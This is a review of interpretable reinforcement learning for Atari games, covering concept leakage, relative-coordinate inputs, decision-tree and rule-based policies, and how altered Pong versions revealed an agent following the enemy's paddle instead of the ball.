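Computing the concepts also removes the problem of concept leakage found in ordinary concept bottlenecks. The value a network outputs for a concept can carry information unrelated to that concept, and the next part of the model can learn to use it. This undermines the explanation, because the model appears to base its answer on "brown wings" when it is using something else encoded in the same number.

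In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem by shrinking the bottleneck in the knee x-ray task from ten concepts to one. As a benchmark, they trained a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A model that passes on only the concept should not beat this benchmark, but the models that learned concepts and answers jointly did so easily. Their bottleneck evidently carried much more than the concept. The joint models' typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 of a grade, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the benchmark. With one particular concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, barely worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten.

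Models that learned the concepts separately from the answers did about as well as the benchmark, which suggested that separate training might solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it does not fully solve it. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but left out all images of 4s and 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image and could not help with any other question. A second network then had to tell from the first network's two concept values whether each digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

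The leak came from soft concepts, which are degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it tends to get a slightly higher value for "is a 4", even though the right answer is no for both. These small differences reflect the digit's shape, and the second network can learn from them.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. If $c$ stands for the hard concept values, $\hat{c}$ for the soft ones and $y$ for the answer, then

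$$I_{\text{leakage}} = I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. Leakage is the amount by which the soft values reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the hard ones.

In a SCoBot with a correct object list, the action selector receives the true value of each concept, so $\hat{c} = c$ and the leakage is zero. This remains true during training because PPO can change how the action selector uses the vertical distance to the ball, but not the subtraction that computes that distance. A learned object extractor would weaken the guarantee, especially if it were also trained on the game's reward, because it could then shift its position estimates slightly to pass on other useful information.

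Leakage can also come from a path that bypasses the concepts, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out. Some earlier concept-based agents had an extra connection that carried unnamed information to the action selector. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left this connection out of SCoBots.

### Correlated concepts

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a second source of leakage, in which a model may base its answer on concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Computing the concepts exactly does not prevent this. In the invented frame, the vertical distance from the player to the ball is −14 and the distance to the enemy is −15. The two are usually close because the enemy's paddle in Pong follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle while a random agent played for 100,000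 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent.

Because the enemy's position predicts the ball's, a policy that lines its paddle up with the enemy will do almost as well in training as one that lines it up with the ball, and the reward gives PPO little reason to prefer either. This shortcut is possible even though both concepts are accurate and neither has extra information hidden in its decimals. A concept bottleneck can make the shortcut visible, as long as someone can read which concepts the action selector uses.

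Hard (yes-or-no) concepts in ordinary models have a similar weakness. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images, although *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that concepts cannot leak if a model learns them separately and rounds them to yes or no. Each random concept carries very little information, but together they narrow down which image the network received. The SCoBot's long vector works in the same way, so removing a single concept may achieve little if the agent can reconstruct it from several others.

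### Positions relative to an anchor object

Comparing every object with every other one is not the only way to give an agent relations. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, pick one important object, the anchor, and describe all the others from its point of view. They call the method Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor (ORCA). In Atari games the anchor is usually the player, and the transformation is just a subtraction:

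$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}$$

where $p_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of object $i$. In the invented frame, the ball moves from (88, 86) to (−52, −14), the enemy from (16, 85) to (−124, −15), and the player to (0, 0). The description grows in proportion to the number of objects instead of with its square. It also keeps the other relations within reach, since subtracting the ball's new position from the enemy's gives (−72, −1), the same difference as before.

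The benefit is clearest in Asterix, where the player collects objects on several horizontal lanes. When a cauldron is just to the player's right, the player should make the same move on every lane. With absolute coordinates, the network has to learn that move separately for each lane because its inputs differ, whereas ORCA gives it the same inputs on every lane.

Derstroff and colleagues tested the method with two kinds of network. One was a small network with a fixed slot for each object, similar to the action selector in a SCoBot before distillation. The other was a transformer, which processes the objects as an unordered set and learns how much weight to give each object when interpreting the others. They call the transformer with ORCA inputs ORBiT. All agents trained with PPO on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five random seeds. The scores below are interquartile means (IQMs) of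 the human-normalised score, where 1 is human level. An IQM averages the middle half of a set of results, which limits the effect of extreme ones. The last two columns show how much score the trained agents lost when they played changed versions of the games without further training.

| Agent | Score (IQM) | Loss on modified games (%) | Loss on shifted frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | 0.69 | 7 | 88 |
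| Small network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 62 | 44 |
| Small network, ORCA | 0.77 | 7 | 5 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 30 | 50 |
| Transformer, ORCA (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4 | 1 |

With absolute positions, both object-based agents scored below the pixel agent, even though they received a clean object list. Using relative positions raised both scores above the pixel agent's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ORBiT runs from 1.04 to 1.16, so its lead is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs.

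ORBiT looks stronger on average than it does game by game. The pixel agent had the higher mean score in eight of the 13 games, including MsPacman (3,907 against 2,449) and Kangaroo (6,188 against 3,526), although the difference was tiny in a few of the eight. ORBiT was far ahead in others, above all in Asterix, where it averaged 213,542 points, compared with 10,848 for the transformer with absolute positions and 2,800 for the pixel agent. Derstroff and colleagues attribute the transformer's unusually large gain from ORCA mainly to a few games such as Asterix.

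In Pong, ORBiT scored 13 and the same transformer with absolute positions scored 18. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, because ORCA discards the player's own place on the screen. But the small network also scored 18 with ORCA inputs, so the missing positions can't fully explain ORBiT's lower score.

The shifted frames moved the whole picture without changing the arrangement of the objects. ORCA agents should be unaffected because their inputs stay the same, and their small losses reflect chance. The modified games from HackAtari are a more informative test. Each of the ten games has one change, such as stopped cars in Freeway or a hidden enemy in Pong. With the enemy hidden, the two agents with absolute positions fell from 18 points to −20 and −19, close to the worst possible score of −21. ORBiT scored 14, and the small network with ORCA scored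 18. The mathematical guarantee covers only shifts of the whole scene, so it does not explain why these agents coped with a hidden enemy.

The pixel agent also coped, scoring 17, whereas the pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues dropped to random play when the researchers hid the enemy. Pixel agents evidently don't always learn the same shortcut. Over the ten modified games, their performance fell hardly more than ORBiT's.

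Another test shuffled the order of the objects. The transformers were unaffected, but the small networks lost between 85 and 93 per cent of their score, with or without ORCA. A SCoBot's concept vector also has fixed slots, so it matters that objects are sorted by distance to the player.

Outside Atari, the differences were larger. In simulated table football, with the ball as the anchor, the transformer with absolute positions scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against ORBiT, and a small network with absolute positions scored 330. In Tag, a simple game that Derstroff and colleagues designed, the player must catch a moving target among five distractors. ORBiT made 22.4 catches in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 for the transformer with absolute positions.

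They also varied the anchor in Tag. Anchoring positions to the target instead of the player still gave 20.7 catches, but a randomly moving distractor gave 0.7 and a fixed landmark gave 1.4. Coordinates measured from a fixed landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, yet the agent gained nothing from them, so most of the benefit in Tag must come from expressing positions relative to an object that matters for the decision. A person has to choose that object for each game, much as a person chooses the functions in a SCoBot. The experiments also assume a perfect object extractor.

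ORCA's robustness may not carry over to SCoBots, which can receive absolute positions as well as relations and might still learn to depend on the positions. ORBiT's policy is also not readable. A person can understand its inputs, such as a ball 52 pixels to the left and 14 pixels up, but a neural network with three attention layers turns them into an action, and its weights are no easier to interpret than a pixel agent's.

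## Making the action choice readable: trees, rules, equations and skills

A policy with named inputs is still not readable if a neural network turns those inputs into an action, and every SCoBot starts out with such a network. In the Pong example, a network with 57 concept values as inputs, two layers of 64 units and the game's six joystick actions as outputs has about 8,000 weights. A person could look up that the ball is 14 pixels above the paddle and that the network chose "up", but not whether the ball, the enemy's paddle or some weighted mixture of all 57 values produced that choice. A saliency map has much the same limitation, except that it marks pixels instead of concepts.

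Delfosse and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Çağlar Aytekin that networks of this type can be rewritten as decision trees. Each unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero, and for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula. A tree that tests the units one by one therefore reproduces the network exactly. But each test would involve a weighted sum of many concepts, and 128 units allow up to $2^{128}$ patterns, so nobody could read the tree. Delfosse and colleagues instead use distillation: they train a much smaller tree to imitate the network and accept that the copy will be imperfect.

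Training a tree directly on the game's reward would avoid the copying, but it is hard. PPO improves a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, and the tests in a tree have no such weights. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that an earlier method for learning tree policies directly did not scale even to cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

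### A three-test tree for Pong

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In the usual kind, each test compares one quantity with a threshold. An invented tree for Pong might have three:

1. Is the ball's horizontal velocity above 0? If not, the ball is moving away and the paddle stays still.
2. If it is, is the vertical distance from the player to the ball more than 5 pixels? If so, the paddle moves down.
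3. If not, is that distance less than −5 pixels? If so, the paddle moves up, and otherwise it stays still.

In the invented frame from the previous section, the ball's velocity is (4, 3) and the vertical distance is −14. The answers to the three tests are yes, no and yes, so the paddle moves up. A person can check this with three comparisons and also find the fault. Up is the wrong direction for this falling ball, and none of the tests uses the ball's vertical velocity, although the concept vector contains it.

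The SCoBot trees work in the same way. In one Skiing frame that Delfosse and colleagues describe, the tree steers right because the left flag of the gate is more than 15 pixels to the skier's right. This reason is sensible, and a person can see it along with the move.

### How VIPER grows a tree from a network

The trees come from VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced. The obvious way to distil a network is to record its play and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into and that the recordings therefore lack. An older algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the student play while the teacher supplies the correct actions. VIPER builds on DAGGER and adds information about how much each mistake costs:

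1. The trained network plays a number of games, and the program records every state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training sample from all the records so far, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be expensive.
3. CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, fits a tree to the sample.
4. The new tree plays, and its own mistakes take it into new states. For each state, the program records the action that the network would have taken.
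5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the tree that does best in validation, which need not be the last one.

The weight in step 2 is

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the future reward that the network can expect from state $s$ and the second term is what it can expect after the worst possible action. Suppose the ball in Pong has just left the player's paddle, and the expected rewards for up, stay and down are 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79. The weight is 0.02, because nothing much depends on the move. When the ball is about to arrive, the three values might be 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7. The weight is then 1.6, so this state is 80 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree has room for only a few distinctions, and the weighting makes it spend them where they affect the score.

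Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often performs far worse. A game lasts $T$ steps and the teacher earns a reward of $T$. One student differs from the teacher in only about one in $T$ states, but one of those states is decisive, so the student earns nothing. Another student differs in a large share of states, none of which matters much, and earns almost as much as the teacher. Counting mismatched actions ranks the first student higher, while the cost-weighted measure ranks the second higher.

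They also prove a bound on how much worse a student can do than its teacher. In games with such decisive states, DAGGER's bound on the loss can grow with the square of the game's length. With cost weighting, the bound grows only in proportion to the length, if the student is accurate in the decisive states. The proof covers only students whose training loss is convex, which rules out trees, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER, although it uses the same idea.

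The weights are less exact for a SCoBot than for a DQN agent, because PPO does not estimate $Q^*$. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(s,a)$$

If the network gives one action a probability of 98 per cent and two others 1 per cent each, the weight is 4.6. If the split is 40, 30 and 30, the weight is 0.3. The weight measures how much more likely the network is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one. This gap is usually larger when more is at stake, but it can also be large when the choice hardly matters.

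In Bastani and colleagues' tests, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. Their tree for Atari Pong used object positions instead of pixels and played perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes.

They were more interested in proving things about a policy than in reading it. In a toy version of Pong where a wall replaces the opponent, the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so the claim that the ball never gets past the paddle becomes a long list of linear inequalities that standard software can check. The software found a starting position from which the tree lost, and making the paddle slightly longer removed this failure. They could not do the same for Atari Pong because the proof requires the equations of the game's motion, which were not available. A network's action choice is much harder to check this way, so even a tree too big for a person to read has an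 advantage over a network.

### Why trees depend on relational concepts

Pruning or adding relational concepts affects a tree much more than a network, because an ordinary tree cannot subtract one input from another. Suppose the agent receives the heights of the ball and the paddle but not the distance between them. The rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" compares the two heights, but each test in the tree compares one input with a fixed number, so no single test can express the rule.

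The tree can only approximate the rule in steps. The paddle's vertical position in Pong ranges from 34 to 190, according to Delfosse and colleagues. If the tree divides this range into ten strips of about 16 pixels, it needs nine tests to separate the strips and one more in each strip to check the ball's vertical position. These 19 tests still leave an error of up to 8 pixels, half the height of the paddle. If the tree receives the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle as an input, it can represent the rule exactly with one test.

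Delfosse and colleagues measured the effect by removing the relation extractor, so that the agents received only object properties. The neural version got significantly worse in only one of nine games, Seaquest, while the tree version got worse in six. They attribute this difference to the network's ability to recompute the relations internally, which a tree cannot do. In most of these games the network had still learned to play well, so the problem arose when a tree had to copy it.

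This finding means that the relation layer matters mainly for trees. A network trained only for a high score could mostly do without it, although Derstroff and colleagues' small networks did benefit from relative positions. The right relations have to be supplied to a tree in advance, because a tree that lacks one either plays worse or approximates it with a long series of thresholds, which is much harder to read.

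*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same weakness by changing the tree. Its method, INTERPRETER, builds on oblique decision trees, in which a single test can combine several inputs, such as "ball height minus paddle height is below −5". It outputs the policy as a program that a person can edit. Delfosse and colleagues cite this work as evidence that distances along one axis are enough for compact trees that play well. A drawback of oblique tests is that they can also combine inputs in ways that mean nothing to a person.

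### What the tree explains

When a distilled tree plays the game, the tests along the path it follows fully explain each action, which no saliency map can do. They don't exactly explain the network the tree imitates, because the two can choose different actions in some states and may reach the same action in different ways.

When concepts are correlated, a tree can match a network's actions but misrepresent how the network chooses them. Suppose a Pong network uses the ball's height to position its paddle. CART, the tree-learning algorithm, receives only concept values and the network's actions. Because the enemy's height follows the ball's so closely, a tree that tests the enemy's height would match the network almost perfectly, and CART might well pick it. The tree would then contain a shortcut that the network didn't have. CART could also produce a tree that follows the ball from a network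 that follows the enemy.

VIPER's extra rounds of play can't show whether an agent uses the ball's position or the enemy's, because the enemy follows the ball in those games too. Only a game in which the enemy doesn't follow the ball can show this. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong tree tests the enemy's height, but claiming that the underlying network also relies on it requires testing the network separately.

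### How large the policies get

Whether a person can read a tree depends mainly on its size. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between trees that are explainable and trees that are "simulatable". A large VIPER tree is explainable in the sense that one can always trace the path by which it reached an action. But a deep tree isn't simulatable, because a person cannot work through the calculation herself. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so some of their size is avoidable.

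There is little evidence about how large SCoBots' decision trees are. Delfosse and colleagues show the decision paths for single frames but report no depths or node counts for their nine games. A later paper, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), prints a full SCoBot policy for Pong, which has about 30 tests even though Pong is one of the simplest Atari games. Some tests are pointless, such as one on the enemy's last movement that leads to the same action either way. Others subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one, such as the ball's x-coordinate from the paddle's y-coordinate. Delfosse and colleagues don't list this relation, and it is hard to say what it would mean in the game.

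A person can still follow a single decision through this tree, since each decision uses only the tests on one path. To answer a question about the whole policy, such as "when does the agent ignore the ball?", they would have to work through the entire tree.

An earlier version of the SCoBot by Delfosse and colleagues used rules instead of a tree, as did Grandien and colleagues. Both used ECLAIRE, an algorithm that turns a trained network and a set of example inputs into rules such as "IF the vertical distance is at most −5 AND the ball's horizontal velocity is above 0 THEN move up". Unlike the paths in a tree, the rules can overlap, so several may apply to the same frame and specify different actions. By default, a vote among these rules decides the action. Grandien and colleagues instead used the applicable rule with the highest confidence.

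ECLAIRE needs varied examples. Grandien and colleagues collected 50,000 by letting the network play while replacing a quarter of its moves with random ones. Like the extra rounds in VIPER, this produces states that the network would not reach by playing well, but the random mistakes may differ from those the finished rules will make.

The resulting rule sets came close to the network's score only in some configurations. IF–THEN form alone does not make a policy readable, and Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are hard to interpret. There are many rules (number not reported), their conditions are long, and rules with conflicting actions can apply at once.

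### Logic rules, equations and mixed policies

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses logic rules instead of a tree. A trained network guides the search for promising rules, and people define the conditions that the rules can contain. In Seaquest, one rule moves the submarine up if the oxygen is low. Another fires left if the submarine faces left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth. Each rule reads almost like an instruction to a human player, but the full Seaquest policy that Emunds and colleagues reprint has 16 rules with 46 conditions. In their tests, NUDGE did well in Kangaroo but averaged only 47 points in Seaquest, so a policy with readable rules can still play poorly.

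INSIGHT, by Lirui Luo and colleagues (2024), expresses the policy as equations and uses a language model to explain them in words. Each equation calculates an action's score from object coordinates, and it can add, multiply and square them, which an ordinary tree cannot do. Emunds and colleagues reprint the five equations for Pong. The longest has more than 20 terms, many of them squares or products of the two paddles' heights at different moments. A reader can easily see that two of the five, including one of the two for moving up, contain no ball coordinate, which is useful to know. But working out by eye what the long equations do in a given frame is about as hard as working out the output of a small network. A reader who relies on the language model's explanation instead has to trust a second system, and that explanation may not match the equations.

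BlendRL, which Shindo and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the logic rules and adds a neural policy for situations the rules do not cover well. A switching mechanism sets how much influence each has. The neural policy makes up for concepts that nobody thought to define, and it helped a great deal in Seaquest, where BlendRL averaged 2,139 points in Emunds and colleagues' tests. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 1,636). When the neural policy is in control, the agent's reasons are as hidden as a pixel agent's, so a person reading the rules needs to know how often that happens.

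### NEXUS: rules for choosing skills

Emunds and colleagues argue that rules about single joystick movements will always become unreadable in complex games. A player thinks "I'm low on air, so I should surface", and the individual movements follow from that. Their system, NEXUS, therefore uses rules to choose a skill, such as surfacing, and leaves the joystick to a neural network trained for that skill. It has three variants, which differ in how they choose the skill:

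- In the symbolic variant, fixed rules choose the skill.
- In the neural variant, a network learns which skill leads to the highest game score.
- In the mixed variant, rules determine which skills are allowed at each moment, and a network picks one of them.

NEXUS plays Seaquest using a few symbolic rules. The submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it goes to a diver if one is available and otherwise fights. NEXUS reapplies the rules at every step, so the submarine can break off a rescue as soon as its oxygen runs low.

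Each skill has its own reward, calculated from the object list. The surfacing skill gets its reward for refilling the oxygen, and the fighting skill for increasing the score without losing a life. All the skills learn from the same recorded play, including frames in which another skill was in control. This works because NEXUS uses a variant of Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and Q-learning can learn about one way of acting from a record of another.

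Emunds and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, read each game's manual and propose the skills, rewards and rules, then corrected its output by hand. They reduced the number of skills from four to three in both Seaquest and Kangaroo, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. One proposed function for Seaquest calculated the number of collected divers as six minus the number on the screen, so with no divers in view the agent would have behaved as though its submarine were full. The finished version reads the game's own counter instead. A mistake like this is much easier to find in a few lines of code than in a network's weights.

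The published sizes of these policies differ by orders of magnitude:

| Policy | Game | Size | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | Pong | Under 1,000 nodes | Actions |
| SCoBot tree | Pong | About 30 tests | Actions |
| INSIGHT equations | Pong | 5 equations, the longest with over 20 terms | Actions |
| NUDGE rules | Seaquest | 16 rules, 46 conditions | Actions |
| NEXUS, symbolic | Seaquest | 4 rules, 4 conditions | Skills |
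| NEXUS, mixed | Seaquest | 2 rules, 3 conditions | Allowed skills |

Emunds and colleagues also estimate how many conditions someone has to check to reach a decision. The average is 23.6 for NUDGE and 3 for symbolic NEXUS, assuming that every rule is equally likely to determine the decision, which is unlikely in real play. More importantly, the two policies do different jobs, because NUDGE's rules choose a joystick action while the NEXUS rules choose only a named skill. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the comparison, and they have not yet tested how well people understand either kind of policy.

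Emunds and colleagues trained agents on Seaquest and Kangaroo for 200 million frames, with six random seeds. They used versions of the games that Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues had rewritten in JAX, part of a suite that the NEXUS paper calls JAXAtari. The baselines were PPO and PQN, a fast variant of DQN. All the agents received object lists, so the experiment does not compare NEXUS with agents that learn from pixels. Besides the score, the researchers measured progress towards the goal in each game's manual, which is to rescue divers in Seaquest and to climb to the captive baby kangaroo in Kangaroo. They then removed the enemies and tested the agents again without further training.

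| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Divers, no enemies | Kangaroo score | Level completed (%) | Level completed, no enemies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33 | 33 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47 | 41 |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71 | 59 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84 | 52 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86 | 72 |
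| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110 | 102 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102 | 118 |

(Values above 100 per cent presumably include progress in the next level.)

All three NEXUS variants got further than the baselines on the manual's goals. In Kangaroo, the symbolic variant scored only slightly more than PQN but completed 84 per cent of the level, compared with 47 per cent for PQN. The baselines mostly scored by fighting, which earns many points and doesn't require climbing.

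Removing the enemies from Seaquest makes the game easier for a person, yet PPO, PQN and neural NEXUS all scored 0 points without them. They still picked up some divers but evidently did not complete the rescues that earn points. The symbolic variant's score rose to 9,417 points because its rules send the submarine to the divers when no enemies are nearby. In Kangaroo, the same change reduced the symbolic variant's progress from 84 to 52 per cent of the level, so fixed rules do not make an agent robust in general.

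NEXUS does not beat the older rule-based systems at these goals. BlendRL rescued more divers, with and without enemies, and both BlendRL and NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the detailed knowledge people wrote into those systems' rules, such as exactly when to fire. NEXUS's advantage is that it gets fairly close with much shorter rules and less manual work.

They also compare NEXUS with SCoBots, listing SCoBots scores of 1,055 in Seaquest and 2,777 in Kangaroo. Those scores come from unguided SCoBots on the original ALE games, where guided SCoBots scored 2,411 and 4,050. JAXAtari scores aren't directly comparable with ALE scores, so neither pair shows which approach plays better.

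Two further tests suggest that the separate skills and the mixed variant's learned choice among them both contribute to the results. When Emunds and colleagues combined the skill rewards into a single reward for an ordinary PQN agent, it learned only one or two of the skills and fell well short of NEXUS, even when the symbolic rules selected which reward applied at each moment. When they replaced the learned choice in the mixed variant with a random choice among the allowed skills, performance dropped in both games, more in Seaquest. The rules do not explain the learned choice, so Emunds and colleagues recommend the symbolic variant to people who care most about interpretability.

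When rules choose between skills instead of single actions, they can reveal only mistakes about goals. A reader can see that the submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is low, and can change the threshold if it surfaces too late, but can't see how the surfacing network steers around a shark or whether it depends on a cue that will disappear in another version of the game. In Pong, "return the ball" would be a reasonable skill, but the rules would look the same whether the agent carried it out by following the ball or the enemy's paddle. A tree over single actions is longer and more tedious to read, but it would show which of the two the agent's decisions depend on.

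## What the Pong agent's concepts revealed and its saliency map did not

Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot for Pong and found that it used the enemy's paddle to position its own. This SCoBot was unguided, meaning nobody had pruned its concepts or added to its reward, so its inputs included the enemy as well as the ball. This reliance on the enemy was not apparent from the scores, since unguided SCoBots averaged 17.2 out of a possible 21 points in Pong and pixel agents averaged 16.4.

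### The tree's test on the enemy

Delfosse and colleagues publish the tree's tests for a single frame, in which the agent moves its paddle up. One test checks whether the vertical distance between the enemy's paddle and the player's is more than 8 pixels. Heights on the Atari screen increase downwards, so a positive distance here should mean that the player's paddle is lower, and moving up brings it level with the enemy's. On their conference poster, they also explain that the player moves up because its vertical distance to the enemy is positive.

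Anyone who knows Pong can see that it is strange to base a move on the enemy's paddle, which is on the far side of the court, when the player has to meet the ball. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

The published tests support the weaker conclusion that the enemy's position affects the move, but they leave open how much the ball's position does. Four of the six tests shown in the diagram compare the height of the player's paddle with the height of the ball, using thresholds of −3, 58, 63 and 72 pixels. The three large thresholds only separate balls far above the paddle from balls even further above it, which is little help in lining up a paddle 16 pixels tall. But the threshold of −3 roughly separates balls above the paddle from balls below it, and an agent that followed the ball would need a test like that. A single frame also uses only one path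 through the tree, and other paths may depend on the ball more.

So even a policy made of named tests needs some interpretation. But the tree supplies a specific claim that an experiment can disprove, namely that the agent moves up when its paddle is more than 8 pixels below the enemy's. Atrey and colleagues found that the explanations people derive from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable. It is hard to imagine a result that would contradict "the agent pays attention to the enemy".

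### Why following the enemy works

The odd test led Delfosse and colleagues to look at how the enemy moves, and they found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. The correlation of 99.6 per cent mentioned earlier is one of three that Delfosse and colleagues calculated from their 100,000 frames of random play, taking the two heights every 10 frames:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Result (%) |
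|---|---|---|
| Pearson | How close the two heights come to a straight line when plotted against each other | 99.6 |
| Spearman | How similarly the two heights rank the frames, from highest to lowest | 99.5 |
| Kendall | The share of pairs of frames that the two heights put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders | 96.4 |

The Kendall figure is lower mainly because it uses a different scale. Ignoring ties, 96.4 per cent means that in about 98 of every 100 pairs of frames, both heights are greater in the same frame.

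A rough calculation shows what this means for an agent. If it estimates the ball's height from the enemy's with a straight-line formula, its typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx 45 \times \sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ball's height. (The value of 45 assumes that the ball's heights are spread evenly over 156 pixels, the range in which the paddle can move.) The paddle extends 8 pixels either side of its centre, so an error of 4 pixels usually does no harm. An agent that copies the enemy should therefore return most balls. The correlation may be somewhat lower in the games of a skilled agent, because skilled agents hit steeper shots and the enemy has trouble keeping up with those.

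This explains why the shortcut works but not why an agent would prefer it to following the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the enemy's paddle the more reliable cue. That is plausible for a pixel agent but less convincing for their SCoBots, which got object positions from the console's memory, where an object that blinks on the screen is still present. Chance may determine which cue a SCoBot learns to follow, since following either one earns almost the same reward.

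### Hiding the enemy and making it stop

Ordinary games can't show which cue an agent uses, so Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on ordinary Pong and tested them on two altered versions. In NoEnemy, the enemy is invisible but still returns the ball. In LazyEnemy, the enemy is visible but, after returning the ball, doesn't move until the player hits the ball back.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe how they made LazyEnemy by overwriting the emulator's memory. Pong stores the height of the enemy's paddle in two of the console's 128 bytes, numbers 21 and 50. Changing byte 50 has no effect, because the game doesn't use the new value and replaces it at the next step. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle. Writing the same number there all the time would freeze the enemy for the whole game, so the program has to decide at every step whether to interfere:

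1. It compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to find out which way the ball is moving.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites byte 21 with the height that the enemy had when it touched the ball.
3. If the ball is moving towards the enemy, the program leaves byte 21 alone and the game moves the enemy as usual.

In the invented Pong frame from earlier, the ball was moving down and to the right and was due to reach the player's side at a height of 125. Tracing its path backwards shows that the enemy must have hit it at a height of about 35. In ordinary Pong, the enemy then follows the ball down, so an agent that copies the enemy ends up in roughly the right place. In LazyEnemy, the enemy stays at 35, so an agent that copies it misses the ball by 90 pixels.

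On NoEnemy, Delfosse and colleagues found that both the pixel agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and several DQN agents dropped in much the same way. They do not report a score for LazyEnemy, but the HackAtari paper does, for pixel agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained with PPO on 10 million frames. They also had at least three people practise ordinary Pong and then play both versions. The scores are averages:

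| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent, trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Pixel agent, trained on LazyEnemy | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

A match ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides. The pixel agent therefore went from winning by about 21 to 5 to losing by about 21 to 8. The other rows rule out the possibility that LazyEnemy is just a harder game. People did about as well on it as on ordinary Pong, and pixel agents trained on LazyEnemy won easily. (These people were weak players, far below the reference human's 14.6, so only the change in their score is informative.)

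### What each test can prove

NoEnemy is the more dramatic of the two tests but also the harder to interpret. A pixel agent has never seen a frame without a left-hand paddle, so its output can go wrong for reasons unrelated to following the enemy.

For a SCoBot, hiding the enemy also changes the input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which uses a later version of the same modification, describes it as removing the enemy from OCAtari's object list. If the SCoBot software then fills the empty slot with zeros, as Grandien and colleagues describe, the distance to the enemy is always 0, so the test "more than 8 pixels" always fails. The agent then loses one of the conditions that make it move up, even if the rest of its tree follows the ball well.

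NoEnemy shows that these agents could not play without the enemy in view, but it doesn't show what they used the enemy for. They didn't need to rely on it, since SCoBots that Delfosse and colleagues trained with the enemy pruned from the object list can play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy.

LazyEnemy is a cleaner test because every object remains visible and looks normal. Only the combination of positions is new, such as a ball near the bottom of the court while the enemy is near the top. Any test of this shortcut must use such combinations because it can distinguish the two cues only when they disagree, which they almost never did in training.

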